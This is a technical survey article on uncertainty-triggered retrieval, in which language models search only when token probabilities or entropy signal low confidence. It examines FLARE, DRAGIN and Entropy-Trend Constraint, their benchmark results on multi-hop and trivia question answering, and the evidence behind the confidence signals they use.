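# Uncertainty-triggered retrieval: language models that search only when they are unsure

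## How a model can decide whether to search

In uncertainty-triggered retrieval, a system built around a language model consults a search engine or document collection only when a measure of the model's confidence is low. Otherwise, it keeps what the model wrote from memory. Researchers also call this adaptive or active retrieval. Skipping a search saves time and money, and it can also prevent errors, because a misleading search result sometimes leads the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Most of the evidence comes from testing small open models on question answering, where answers are easy to check against a reference.

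### Memory and retrieved text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it takes the likeliest token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability sits on "Paris". After the same words about a little-known province, it may spread over a dozen names. Entropy puts a number on that spread: it is the sum of −p log p over all tokens, which comes to zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probabilities even out. The model computes these figures anyway, so they are cheap raw material for a confidence signal, meaning any number one can take from the model that should rise with the chance that its text is correct. (Entropy falls as confidence rises, so it enters with its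 sign reversed.)

A closed-book answer is one the model gives from memory alone. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the alternative, retrieval-augmented generation, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. For every question, a retriever picked the few best-matching passages, and BART, a model with 400 million parameters, wrote an answer from the question and the passages. On questions that people had typed into Google, the system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best closed-book model, which had 11 billion parameters. The system still got 11.8% of the questions right when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, which shows that memory also contributed.

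That system searched once per question. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares this schedule with two others. Searching once works well when the question makes clear what to look up. It works less well for long texts, since a search for "Joe Biden" may return nothing about Biden's schooling. Other systems search at fixed intervals, such as every token, every 16 tokens or every sentence, and use the text just written as the query. That text may have little to do with what comes next, and the searches happen whether or not the model needs help. Systems that search on demand use a rule, called the trigger, to determine when to search.

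### The loop

Most on-demand systems run a similar loop. The model drafts the next stretch of text from memory, and a surrounding program estimates the model's confidence in the draft and compares it with a threshold. If confidence is high enough, the model keeps the draft and moves on. Otherwise, the program forms a query, fetches passages, adds them to the prompt and has the model rewrite the stretch before continuing. The stretch may be a sentence, as in Jiang and colleagues' method FLARE, or a whole answer. Some systems, such as Self-RAG, replace this external test by training the model to emit a special token when it needs documents.

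Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Joe Biden, and the model reliably recalls his profession but may get his university wrong. That error is an example from Jiang and colleagues, but the probabilities here are invented. The model searches when its signal, the lowest token probability in the sentence, falls below a threshold of 0.5.

1. The model drafts "Joe Biden is an American politician." No token falls below 0.9, so the sentence stands.
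2. The model drafts "Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania." The last word had a probability of 0.35, with "Delaware" close behind at 0.30. The trigger fires.
3. The program needs a query. The draft itself would send the search engine after Biden and Pennsylvania together, which could bring back passages that seem to confirm the mistake. A question, "Which university did Joe Biden attend?", leaves the doubtful word out.
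4. A passage comes back that names the University of Delaware. With the passage in its prompt, the model rewrites the sentence correctly and drafts the next one from the corrected text.

With a threshold of 0.3, the system would have missed the error. A threshold of zero means it never searches, so it is a closed-book model. If the threshold is raised to one, the system searches at practically every sentence, which amounts to searching at a fixed interval.

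### Right and wrong decisions

Whether a search was worth making depends on what the model would have written without it.

| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed-book text right** | Correct, at no extra cost | Needless retrieval: a cost, and a risk of harm |
| **Closed-book text wrong** | Missed retrieval, if a search would have corrected the text | Rescue, if the passages hold the answer and the model uses it |

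Counts in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) show that the conditions in the bottom row matter a good deal. The paper introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from database facts ("In what city was X born?"), many of them about obscure people and works. GPT-3 (davinci-003) answered the questions closed-book and then again with the single best-matching Wikipedia paragraph. It was right both times on 24% of the questions and wrong both times on 49%. Adding the paragraph turned a wrong answer right on 17% and a right answer wrong on 10%.

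GPT-3 would score 34% if it never searched and 41% if it always searched. A perfect trigger, which searched exactly when searching helped, would reach 51%. It would beat always searching only by avoiding searches that turned correct answers into wrong ones. GPT-3 was wrong from memory on 66% of the questions, but not all of these counted as missed retrievals, because a search would have corrected its answer on only 17% of all questions.

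The 49% that stayed wrong were wrong with or without search, so searching for them wasted money. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a broader term, over-searching, for any search that fails to improve the response. In its experiments, search generally improved answers to answerable questions but made models worse at abstaining (declining to answer) when a question had no answer, an effect that accuracy figures don't show.

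A search can fail because the retriever misses the right passage or because the model fails to use it. In the PopQA experiment, the retrieved paragraph contained the correct answer for 88% of the questions that GPT-3 got right only with retrieval, but for just 14% of those it got right only without retrieval, so most of the harm came from bad passages. Still, on roughly 7% of all questions, GPT-3 answered incorrectly even though the paragraph contained the answer. These were about one in six of the questions for which the retriever found the answer.

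*Know Before You Fetch* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) shows most clearly how much the collection matters, because it tests the same models on the same questions with two different sources of passages. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered 54.1% of some 2,000 trivia questions correctly from memory. Five passages from a small pool that usually contained the answer raised this to 84.1%. Five passages from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages raised it only to 55.5%, because they changed 14.7% of the answers from wrong to right and 13.2% from right to wrong. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the Wikipedia passages lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 61.6%. Each model's own knowledge was the same in every run, so even a trigger that perfectly located the knowledge boundary (the line between what a model can answer correctly from memory and what it cannot) would not be enough to predict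 whether a search would help.

Retrieval can also come too late, after an error has entered the text and shaped what follows. If "Pennsylvania" is left uncorrected, the next sentence may put Biden's student years in Philadelphia, and a search at that point starts from the wrong city. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which models kept supporting an early false claim that they could identify as false in isolation.

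### Scoring the answers

All of these percentages depend on what counts as a correct answer. Exact match gives credit only when the answer equals a reference answer, usually after a program strips capitals, punctuation and articles. Token-level F1 gives partial credit by taking the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "University of Delaware", the answer "University of Delaware in Newark" scores zero on exact match and 0.75 on F1 (precision 3/5, recall 1). "University of Pennsylvania" also scores zero on exact match, but its F1 is 0.67 because two of its three words match, even though it names the wrong university. A third, more lenient measure accepts any answer that contains the reference; both the PopQA paper and Dong and colleagues use it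 for their accuracy figures.

The choice of accuracy measure can change how useful search appears. On questions from Google users, Qwen3-32B was about as accurate with five Wikipedia passages as without them by the lenient measure (34.6% against 34.8%), but its F1 score was lower with the passages (0.215 against 0.264). Dong and colleagues attribute the F1 gap to the model writing longer answers when it had passages to read.

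Besides PopQA, five test sets recur in this literature:

- TriviaQA, from Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has 95,000 question-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts.
- Natural Questions consists of real, anonymized queries to the Google search engine.
- HotpotQA, from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has 113,000 multi-hop questions, which require the reader to combine facts from several Wikipedia documents.
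- 2WikiMultihopQA, from *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), has multi-hop questions generated from templates and logical rules, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?"
- ASQA, from *ASQA* (2022), pairs 6,316 ambiguous questions with long answers that cover every reading. "Where do the Philadelphia Eagles play their home games?" could be asking for a city, a sports complex or a stadium.

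### Scoring the signal

A confidence signal needs a score of its own, and there are two quite different things to ask of it. One is calibration. A signal is calibrated if, among all answers with confidence 0.7, 70% are correct, and likewise at every other level. The other is ranking, whether right answers tend to get higher values than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer outranks a randomly chosen wrong one:

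AUROC = Pr(cᵢ > cⱼ | answer i is right, answer j is wrong)

Here c is the confidence, and ties are ignored. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A confidence signal can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. Qwen3-8B answered 54.1% of its trivia questions correctly, so a program that reported a confidence of 0.541 for every question would be perfectly calibrated on that set. But it would be useless for deciding when to search, because no threshold could separate one question from another. A signal that gave 0.98 for every right answer and 0.95 for every wrong one would be very poorly calibrated, yet a threshold of 0.96 would separate them perfectly.

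For a trigger, then, ranking usually matters more than calibration. Developers can choose the threshold by trying several on questions with known answers, and if they do this again after any rescaling that preserves the order, the same questions can fall on each side. When Dong and colleagues recalibrated their signals, the search decisions stayed the same in all 50 combinations of signal and setting. Calibration matters when nobody has tuned the threshold this way, as when a rule compares the probability of error directly with the relative cost of a search.

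### The premise

Uncertainty-triggered retrieval assumes that when a language model gives its own words a low probability, it often lacks the relevant knowledge. Jiang and colleagues state this premise in almost those terms and cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic of models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

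The best-known result from Kadavath and colleagues is that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they saw lettered options and had only to pick a letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. In a second experiment, they trained the models to predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly. For the largest model, this prediction reached an AUROC of 0.864 on unseen TriviaQA questions, which is good evidence of self-knowledge, the ability to tell whether it knows the answer to a question. After training on trivia alone, the figure dropped to 0.606 on a task of filling in a missing word. The prediction also changed when the prompt included a relevant document. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model's estimate of its chance of answering correctly rose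 from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was in the prompt.

Neither experiment tests the token probabilities of a freely written answer, which a word-probability trigger relies on. Kadavath and colleagues come closer in an appendix, where they looked at the average log-probability of an answer's tokens and the entropy over 200 sampled answers. On TriviaQA, both signals partly separated right answers from wrong ones. On programming problems, the entropy signal got worse as the models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. The researchers concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer.

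Earlier evidence was even less favourable. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested the older models T5, BART and GPT-2 and found their probabilities poorly calibrated on question answering. The 2023 paper nonetheless cites this study too in support of the premise.

Probabilities may also be less reliable for chat models and free text. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models that had only been pretrained. When they examined models trained further on human feedback, as chat assistants usually are, the probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, although flattening them with one uniform adjustment corrected most of the error. In free text, a low probability may reflect uncertainty about wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability between them even though they give the same answer. Lin and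 colleagues warn against computing entropy over tokens for this reason.

A trigger also relies on the model being right when it is confident, because confident text does not set off a search. If the model had given "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.9, the error would have stayed in the biography at any ordinary threshold. Researchers have since tested how often low confidence marks a real gap in the model's knowledge, and how often the model is confident despite having one.

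## Searching when a drafted sentence contains an improbable word

FLARE (Forward-Looking Active REtrieval augmented generation) extended confidence-triggered search to long answers. Earlier selective systems decided whether to search once per question, based on the popularity of its subject or the probabilities of the model's answer. FLARE decides again at every sentence as it writes the answer. It needs no training and works with any model whose operator can see the probability of each token. Jiang and colleagues built it around OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which also produced the PopQA counts.

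### The algorithm

Before the model writes anything, the program searches once with the user's question, regardless of the model's confidence, and puts the results in the prompt for the first sentence. From the second sentence on, the program runs the loop described earlier, one sentence at a time, using the lowest token probability as the signal. The model drafts from the question and the answer so far, with no retrieved passages in the prompt. It writes 64 tokens, which is longer than most sentences, and the program keeps only the first sentence. If the program then searches, it puts the retrieved passages before the question in the prompt for the rewrite.

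In symbols, let x be the question, y the answer so far, ŝ the draft, θ the threshold, and D(q) the passages that query q brings back:

next sentence = ŝ, if every token of ŝ has probability ≥ θ

next sentence = LM(D(q), x, y), otherwise

Jiang and colleagues used development questions to choose θ for each task, settling on 0.8 for three of their four test sets and 0.4 for the other. A threshold of 0.8 is strict, since a sentence passes only if the model gave every token it chose a probability of at least 0.8.

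The model writes the later drafts without retrieved passages, so their probabilities reflect what it can write from memory and from the answer so far. The program discards old passages at each new search to keep the prompt within the model's length limit. It may therefore have to search again for a fact needed for the fifth sentence, even if a passage fetched for the second sentence contained it.

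The rule tests only drafts, so once the model has rewritten a sentence using the retrieved passages, the program keeps the new version even if it contains improbable tokens. The program also doesn't return to earlier sentences. It can catch an error in a low-probability word before later text builds on it, which is an advantage over systems that search only after a sentence is finished, but an error to which the model assigns high probability stays in the answer.

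### The draft as a query

One example question from Jiang and colleagues is "Why did the founder of Versus die?" A good answer first identifies the founder as Gianni Versace and then says he was shot in Miami Beach in 1997. If the model searched with the first sentence before writing the second, it would look up the founding of Versus again. A draft of the second sentence makes a better query, even if it gets the date or place wrong, because it links Versace's name with a death.

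Mistakes in the draft also end up in the query, as with the University of Pennsylvania in the Biden biography. FLARE has two ways to address this problem.

The first is masking, in which the program deletes every token whose probability is below a second threshold, β, and searches with the remaining text, here "Joe Biden attended the University of". Most of the experiments used BM25, a standard retriever that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, so a wrong name can harm the search results more than a wrong common word.

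The second remedy is to turn the doubtful part into a question. The program picks out each span of text with probabilities below β. It then gives another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, the text so far and asks for a question that the span would answer, such as the one about Biden's university. A wrong span can still lead to the right question, because its place in the sentence shows what kind of fact is needed. The program runs one search per question and interleaves the results into a single ranked list.

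Both remedies work only if the model gives the wrong word a low enough probability. In the experiments, β was 0.4 and θ was usually 0.8. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gave "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.5. That is low enough to trigger a search but too high for masking, so the wrong name would stay in the query. It would also stay if the model were sure of "Pennsylvania" and another word triggered the search.

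Later work gives some reason to worry about using drafts as queries. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) had language models write passages about factual claims, then searched for evidence with those passages. On 6,666 claims from the FEVER test set, a plain BM25 search with the claim found 31% of the relevant evidence among its top five results. Adding a passage by GPT-4o-mini raised this to 36.4%. The gain came from claims where the model could already produce the answer. The search found 40.5% of the evidence when the passage contained a sentence that followed from the true evidence, and 23.8% when it did not.

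The comparison does not prove that bad passages caused the shortfall, because the 31% covers all claims, and the claims the model knew least about may be hard to research by any method. Yoon and colleagues also did not mask anything. Still, FLARE searches when the model seems unsure, which is when a draft is least likely to contain the right facts.

### Letting the model write its own searches

Jiang and colleagues also tried a variant, FLARE-instruct, that prompts the model to write search commands instead of using word probabilities to decide when to search. The prompt begins with a few examples of text containing search commands. In one, a command to search for "Ghana flag red meaning" interrupts a sentence about Ghana's flag, just before the words explaining that red stands for the blood of martyrs. The prompt then gives examples of the task itself and an instruction to combine searching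 with the task. Whenever the model writes a search command, the program pauses generation, runs the search, adds the retrieved passages to the prompt and resumes generation.

The model tended to write too few commands, and when it wrote too many, they disrupted the answer. The researchers made commands more likely by adding 2.0 to the raw score of the opening bracket that starts each one, which multiplies the odds of that token by about seven. To prevent too many commands, the program deleted each one from the text after running it and blocked the bracket for the next few tokens.

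Even with these adjustments, the variant answered 42.4% of the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA correctly, against 51.0% for the version that uses probabilities. Jiang and colleagues found the variant's queries unreliable and concluded that it is hard to use general instructions and examples to teach a model to search. They could not train text-davinci-003, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to request documents.

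### Long sentences and unusual wording

Since one improbable token is enough to start a search, long sentences trigger more searches than short ones. Suppose that each token independently has a 2% chance of falling below θ. A sentence of n tokens then triggers a search with probability

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each token has a 2% chance of triggering a search, the chance for the whole sentence is 18% at 10 tokens, 33% at 20 and 55% at 40, although the model is equally sure of its words in all three cases. The chance per token would have to fall to 1% to bring the 40-token sentence down to 33%. These numbers are only illustrative because they treat tokens as independent. In real text, improbable tokens tend to cluster in one name or date, so the rate climbs more slowly with length. But 2% is plausible, given that 30% to 60% of sentences triggered a search in the experiments, depending on the task. If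 sentences averaged 20 tokens, the same formula would give those rates with a chance per token of 1.8% to 4.5%.

An improbable token doesn't necessarily signal a doubtful fact, either, since the model may only be uncertain about wording. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) describe a second harmless cause in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*. Partway through a biography, a model may be uncertain whether to give the year of graduation or the field of study next. All three kinds of uncertainty lower the probability of the next word, but only uncertainty about the fact itself, such as whether the person studied painting, acting or sculpture, bears on whether the sentence is true. At a threshold of 0.8, two equally likely synonyms are enough to trigger a search.

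In one example, a model wrote a short biography of Madonna and got the number of awards wrong. A score based on raw word probabilities flagged a true claim instead, while a score that discounted the model's uncertainty about wording and topic flagged the error.

This problem probably affected FLARE's experiments less than it would affect ordinary use. The prompt for 2WikiMultihopQA contained eight worked answers in much the same style: a certain person directed the film, that person died on a certain date, so the answer is that date. A model that imitates this pattern has few choices of wording, so a low probability is more likely to fall on a name or a date. Someone who asks a chat assistant an open question gives it no such pattern to imitate.

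In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested FLARE's signal, the lowest token probability, as a detector of wrong answers. With Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open models with about 7 billion parameters, it worked fairly well on short factual questions, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.84 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It failed on longer responses. Its AUROC was 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, on 899 responses that people had checked for unsupported statements, and it averaged 0.49 on 847 open-ended responses on subjects from science to mathematics.

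Averaging each word's probability with its neighbour's before taking the minimum raised these two figures to 0.59 and 0.60. This fits the suspicion that isolated odd words were part of the problem, but the improved signal was still weak. FLARE tests one sentence at a time, so it should do better than a single minimum over a whole response. Also, in the second test, the models were scoring text they had not written.

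### The original experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE on four kinds of task, using at most 500 examples from each dataset because of the cost. 2WikiMultihopQA has multi-hop questions, and ASQA has ambiguous ones. They also used an easier version of ASQA with a hint about what was ambiguous, such as which venue the question meant. From StrategyQA they used 229 yes-or-no questions, such as "Would a pear sink in water?", which take some general knowledge and reasoning. In WikiAsp, the task is to summarize a subject under given headings, such as the academics and history of a school in Oregon.

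The program searched Wikipedia with BM25 for the first three sets. For WikiAsp it used Bing, and the researchers blocked Wikipedia and related sites because the reference summaries come from there. The program put two to five documents in the prompt, depending on the task.

The table compares FLARE with answering without search, searching once with the user's question, and two methods that search on a fixed schedule, using the text just written as the query. The scores are percentages of exact matches, except for WikiAsp, where they come from UniEval, an automatic measure of factual consistency.

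| Test set | No retrieval | One search | Search every 16 tokens | Search every sentence | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.2 | 39.4 | 43.2 | 39.0 | 51.0 |
| StrategyQA | 72.9 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 77.3 |
| ASQA | 33.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| ASQA with hint | 40.1 | 43.2 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| WikiAsp | 47.1 | 52.4 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

FLARE came first in every row, but the margins vary. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it answered 58 more of the 500 questions correctly than a single search did. Multi-hop questions suit FLARE because the program can't look up the second fact until the model has written the first. Question decomposition came second at 47.8%, 16 questions behind FLARE. Its prompt contains hand-written examples that split a question into smaller ones, and the program searches whenever the model writes a sub-question. FLARE did not need sub-questions written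 for the task.

On StrategyQA, a single search lowered the number of questions the model got right from 167 to 157 out of 229, while FLARE raised it to 177. A search on the full question about the pear will tend to find passages about pears or water, when the useful fact is the density of a pear. A drafted sentence about density would be a better query. However, each difference is only ten questions, so modest luck could have produced much of either one.

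On ASQA and WikiAsp, FLARE beat a single search by about one point. For comparison, an accuracy near 50% measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points. FLARE also had more settings to adjust, and the researchers chose its thresholds and query type for each task, whereas the 16-token schedule kept an interval from earlier work. Every schedule beat the closed-book answers on these two test sets, which shows that searching helps, but the results are weak evidence that FLARE's way of searching is better than a single search at the start.

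### What the trigger contributed

FLARE differs from a fixed schedule in when it searches and what it searches for. To isolate the effect of the query, Jiang and colleagues made the program search at every sentence, whatever the probabilities, and changed only the text it searched with. On 2WikiMultihopQA, searching with the previous sentence scored 39.0%, and searching with a draft of the next sentence scored 48.8%. On ASQA with hints, the scores were 42.5% and 45.9%.

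Most of FLARE's advantage over the sentence-by-sentence schedule therefore came from using the drafted next sentence as the query. On 2WikiMultihopQA, this change accounted for 9.8 of the 12 points between them, without any confidence trigger. On ASQA with hints, the complete method reached 46.2%, 0.3 points more than searching with every draft.

Tests with longer stretches of past text fit the same explanation. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the model scored 43.2% when the query was the last 16 tokens and 43.6% when it was the last 32. The score fell to 40.0% with 48 tokens and 39.0% with everything written so far. Searching every 16 tokens may work better than using the previous sentence as the query because the model can search in the middle of a sentence, using the first half to find information for the second.

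Masking explains some of the remaining 2.2 points. The score on 2WikiMultihopQA was 48.8% without masking, 49.8% when the program removed tokens with a probability below 0.2, and 51.0% when the threshold was 0.4. It fell to 50.6% at 0.6, presumably because masking started to delete useful words. The best and worst scores differ by 11 questions out of 500. The unmasked run has the same exact-match, F1, precision and recall figures as the run that searched at every sentence, and they may be the same run. If so, the masking test also changed how often the program searched, and we can't tell how much of the gain came from the trigger.

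Masking and generated questions worked about equally well. On ASQA with hints, masking scored 45.7% and generated questions scored 46.2%. Both scored 53.4 on WikiAsp. Masking takes less computation because it needs no second model and runs only one search per sentence.

The most direct evidence about the trigger comes from varying θ from 0 (never search) to 1 (search at practically every sentence) and plotting accuracy against the share of sentences that led to a search. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy levelled off once that share passed 60%, so avoiding further searches only saved money. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell when the program searched for more than half of the sentences, because unneeded passages misled the model, so the trigger also prevented errors. Across the test sets, searching for 40% to 80% of sentences usually gave good results.

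These curves show that moderate searching can match or beat constant searching, but not that improbable words pick out the right sentences to search on. One could test this by searching on the same share of sentences, chosen at random, and checking whether accuracy drops. Jiang and colleagues report no such comparison, so their experiments are stronger evidence for the forward-looking query than for the confidence signal.

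### Limits and cost

FLARE brought no significant gains on two other test sets that Jiang and colleagues tried, Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5. Wizard of Wikipedia consists of conversations with replies of about 20 tokens, which leaves little room for a second search to help. ELI5 asks for in-depth answers to open-ended questions. A single search did not significantly improve on closed-book answers there either, which the researchers attributed to known difficulties in basing such answers on retrieved text and in grading them.

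The method also makes an answer take much more work to generate. For a ten-sentence answer in which five sentences trigger a search, the program calls the model ten times for drafts and five times for rewrites, and it runs six searches, including the opening one. The drafts alone total 640 tokens, for an answer of perhaps 200. If the program generates questions, each doubtful span adds another model call and another search. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in the notes to their published code that experiments are relatively expensive for this reason.

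FLARE also adds computation by putting new passages in front of the question. A language model can normally store its intermediate results for text it has already read, so each further token takes little computation. But those results depend on the text that comes before, so the model can't reuse them once the passages change. In a simple implementation, it has to process the question and the whole answer so far again after each search. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model designed to read the passages separately from the rest could avoid this.

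Users also have to wait. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that FLARE must generate the low-confidence text before it can start a search. When a sentence is low-confidence, the user sees nothing new until FLARE has drafted it, run the search and then rewritten it.

Nobody can now repeat the original runs exactly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists January 4, 2024 as the shutdown date for text-davinci-003. PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025) reports that Microsoft set that date in 2025 as the end of the Bing search service used in the WikiAsp test. Later researchers have had to rerun FLARE on other models.

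## Other ways to read uncertainty from word probabilities

FLARE judges a sentence by its least likely token, whether that token is a name or one of two interchangeable adjectives. Several later methods also need no training and use the model's word probabilities, but in different ways. DRAGIN gives more weight to tokens that later text depends on. Entropy-Trend Constraint looks for sudden changes in entropy, aiming to search before an error appears. TARG decides just once whether to search, using a short draft that the model writes before its answer.

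### Weighting each token by its influence

A model's uncertainty about a word matters little if the word carries no facts and nothing later depends on it. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, therefore multiply three numbers for each token i:

score(i) = Hᵢ × aᵢ × sᵢ

Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's probabilities at position i. sᵢ is 0 for function words such as "the" and "of", and 1 for all other tokens. aᵢ measures influence using attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. When the model processes a token, it divides a total weight of one among that token and those before it. aᵢ is the largest weight that token i receives from any later token in the model's last layer.

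Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's entropy is 1.5 at an adjective and 1.2 at a name. If the largest weight from any later token is 0.1 for the adjective and 0.6 for the name, the scores are 0.15 and 0.72. At a threshold of 0.6, only the name triggers a search.

The program can't score a token until the model has written some text after it. If a token's score exceeds the threshold, the program deletes that token and everything after it, runs a search, and has the model continue from there with three retrieved passages in its prompt.

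The program also uses attention to build the query. It takes the 25 or 35 earlier tokens that received the most weight from the doubtful token, including words from the question, and puts them in their original order. It leaves the doubtful token out of the query.

One example question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played. Llama 2 correctly named the Androscoggin Bank Colisée but put its capacity at 4,250. DRAGIN cut the text before that number and searched for "seat Androscoggin Bank Colisée seating capacity", which returned a passage with the right figure, 3,677. FLARE searched one sentence earlier, because "Lewiston", "home", "Androscoggin" and "Bank" all had low probabilities. It then masked those words, deleting them from the query although they were correct, and the search failed. Rare names often get low probabilities even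 when they are right, and they are also the most useful words in a search query.

Su and colleagues tested DRAGIN on three chat models (two sizes of Llama 2, and Vicuna-13B), with about 1,000 questions per test set. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, DRAGIN answered 31.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 26.3% for a single search, 22.3% for no search and 18.0% for FLARE. It also led on 2WikiMultihopQA. But a single search did better than DRAGIN on IIRC, a reading-comprehension test (19.6% against 18.5%), and the smaller Llama 2 did better on StrategyQA with no search than with DRAGIN (65.9% against 64.1%).

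As with FLARE, part of the gain came from the query. On HotpotQA, the researchers kept DRAGIN's timing and changed only the query. The 13B model scored 25.5% with the previous sentence, 26.2% with FLARE's masked sentence and 31.4% with the attention-based query. It scored 26.7% when it searched after every sentence, using that sentence as the query, so DRAGIN's timing alone brought no gain here.

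On IIRC, DRAGIN's timing did help. When the query was always the last sentence, the same model scored 18.7% with DRAGIN's timing, 17.1% when it searched at every sentence and 12.8% with FLARE's timing. Keeping DRAGIN's timing but switching to the attention-based query left the score about the same, at 18.5%.

DRAGIN did not always search selectively. On StrategyQA, the 13B model triggered 4.8 searches per question, close to the 4.9 it made when it searched at every sentence. Weighting also cannot help when the model's uncertainty is low on an error. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DRAGIN's uncertainty was low on an incorrect name for a film's director.

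### Searching when entropy changes suddenly

Cutting the text at a doubtful token removes an error at that token, but not one that came before it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, call a search late if it happens after the model has written incorrect tokens. For the paper, three experts checked 100 randomly chosen cases from 2WikiMultihopQA and judged about 33% of DRAGIN's cases to be late.

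Their remedy, Entropy-Trend Constraint (ETC), looks at how entropy changes from one token to the next, after dropping function words. The first difference, H(i+1) − H(i), is the size of one step. The second difference measures how much the step itself has changed:

Δ²H(i) = H(i+2) − 2H(i+1) + H(i)

For entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the steps are 0.1 and 0.6, so the second difference is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A steady climb from 0.2 to 0.55 to 0.9 has a second difference of zero, although it ends at the same entropy.

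One odd token can produce a large second difference, so ETC averages each value with the one before it and gives less weight to whichever lies further from the running mean. Write d for the current second difference, d′ for the previous one and E for the mean of all second differences so far. The smoothed value is

w·d + (1 − w)·d′, where w = |d′ − E| / (|d − E| + |d′ − E|)

Suppose the text began with two more tokens, making the entropies 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The second differences are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.1. The latest value is 0.4 from the mean and the previous one is 0.2 away, so w is one third and the smoothed value is about 0.37.

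The program searches when the smoothed value, ignoring its sign, reaches a threshold. Li and colleagues tuned the threshold for each model and test set and chose values from 0.75 to 1.5, so neither 0.5 nor 0.37 would trigger a search. Because the program ignores the sign, it can also search when the model has just become more certain. Entropies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give −0.8 before smoothing, which is large enough to reach the lowest threshold. If the model stays equally uncertain over many tokens, the value is zero and the program does not search.

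ETC uses DRAGIN's attention-based method to form queries, so comparing the two mainly tests the timing of retrieval. The table shows average scores in percent, combining exact match, F1 and accuracy, over the four test sets that Su and colleagues used.

| Model | No search | One search | FLARE | DRAGIN | ETC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.7 | 27.1 | 23.6 | 30.7 | 34.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.0 | 37.5 | 29.5 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
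| Vicuna 13B | 28.5 | 31.3 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

(The separate scores printed for ETC with Llama 3 average 40.7 instead of 42.0, so one of them is probably a misprint. Either figure is the highest in its row.)

FLARE did worse than not searching at all with all three models, although it had beaten every alternative with text-davinci-003. With Llama 3, DRAGIN also did worse than a single search at the start. ETC scored highest in every row of the table and needed fewer searches, averaging 1.3 per question compared with 3.3 for DRAGIN. Its lead was less consistent with Llama 2 13B, where DRAGIN beat it on HotpotQA with 31.4% exact match to 27.5%.

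The second difference contributed little to these gains. With Llama 2 7B, a version of ETC that used only the first difference averaged 34.1, compared with 34.4 for the full method. Removing the smoothing lowered the score by one point. Most of the advantage over DRAGIN therefore seems to come from simply reacting to changes in entropy.

The experts judged 22% of ETC's cases to be late, against 33% of DRAGIN's. With 100 cases per method, chance could explain part of this gap. The experts also labelled 95% of DRAGIN's searches and 79% of ETC's as needless, supposedly because the model could have answered correctly without them. That seems inconsistent with closed-book scores below 20% on the same test set. They may have counted every search that failed to improve the answer as needless. Li and colleagues do this elsewhere, calling 44 of 54 searches at the first token redundant because the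 answer was no better than without retrieval.

While testing their own rival method, Min and colleagues reran the published code on five newer models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. ETC had a higher exact-match score than DRAGIN in nine of ten comparisons across these models and two multi-hop test sets. But ETC beat a single search in only five comparisons, and DRAGIN in only two. On HotpotQA, four of the five models scored lower with DRAGIN than with no search.

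Even the two groups' baseline results conflict. With Llama 3 8B on 2WikiMultihopQA, a single search raised exact match from 17.4% to 24.1% in Li and colleagues' runs but lowered it from 29.5% to 12.9% in Min and colleagues' runs. Differences in set-up can evidently affect scores more than differences between triggers do.

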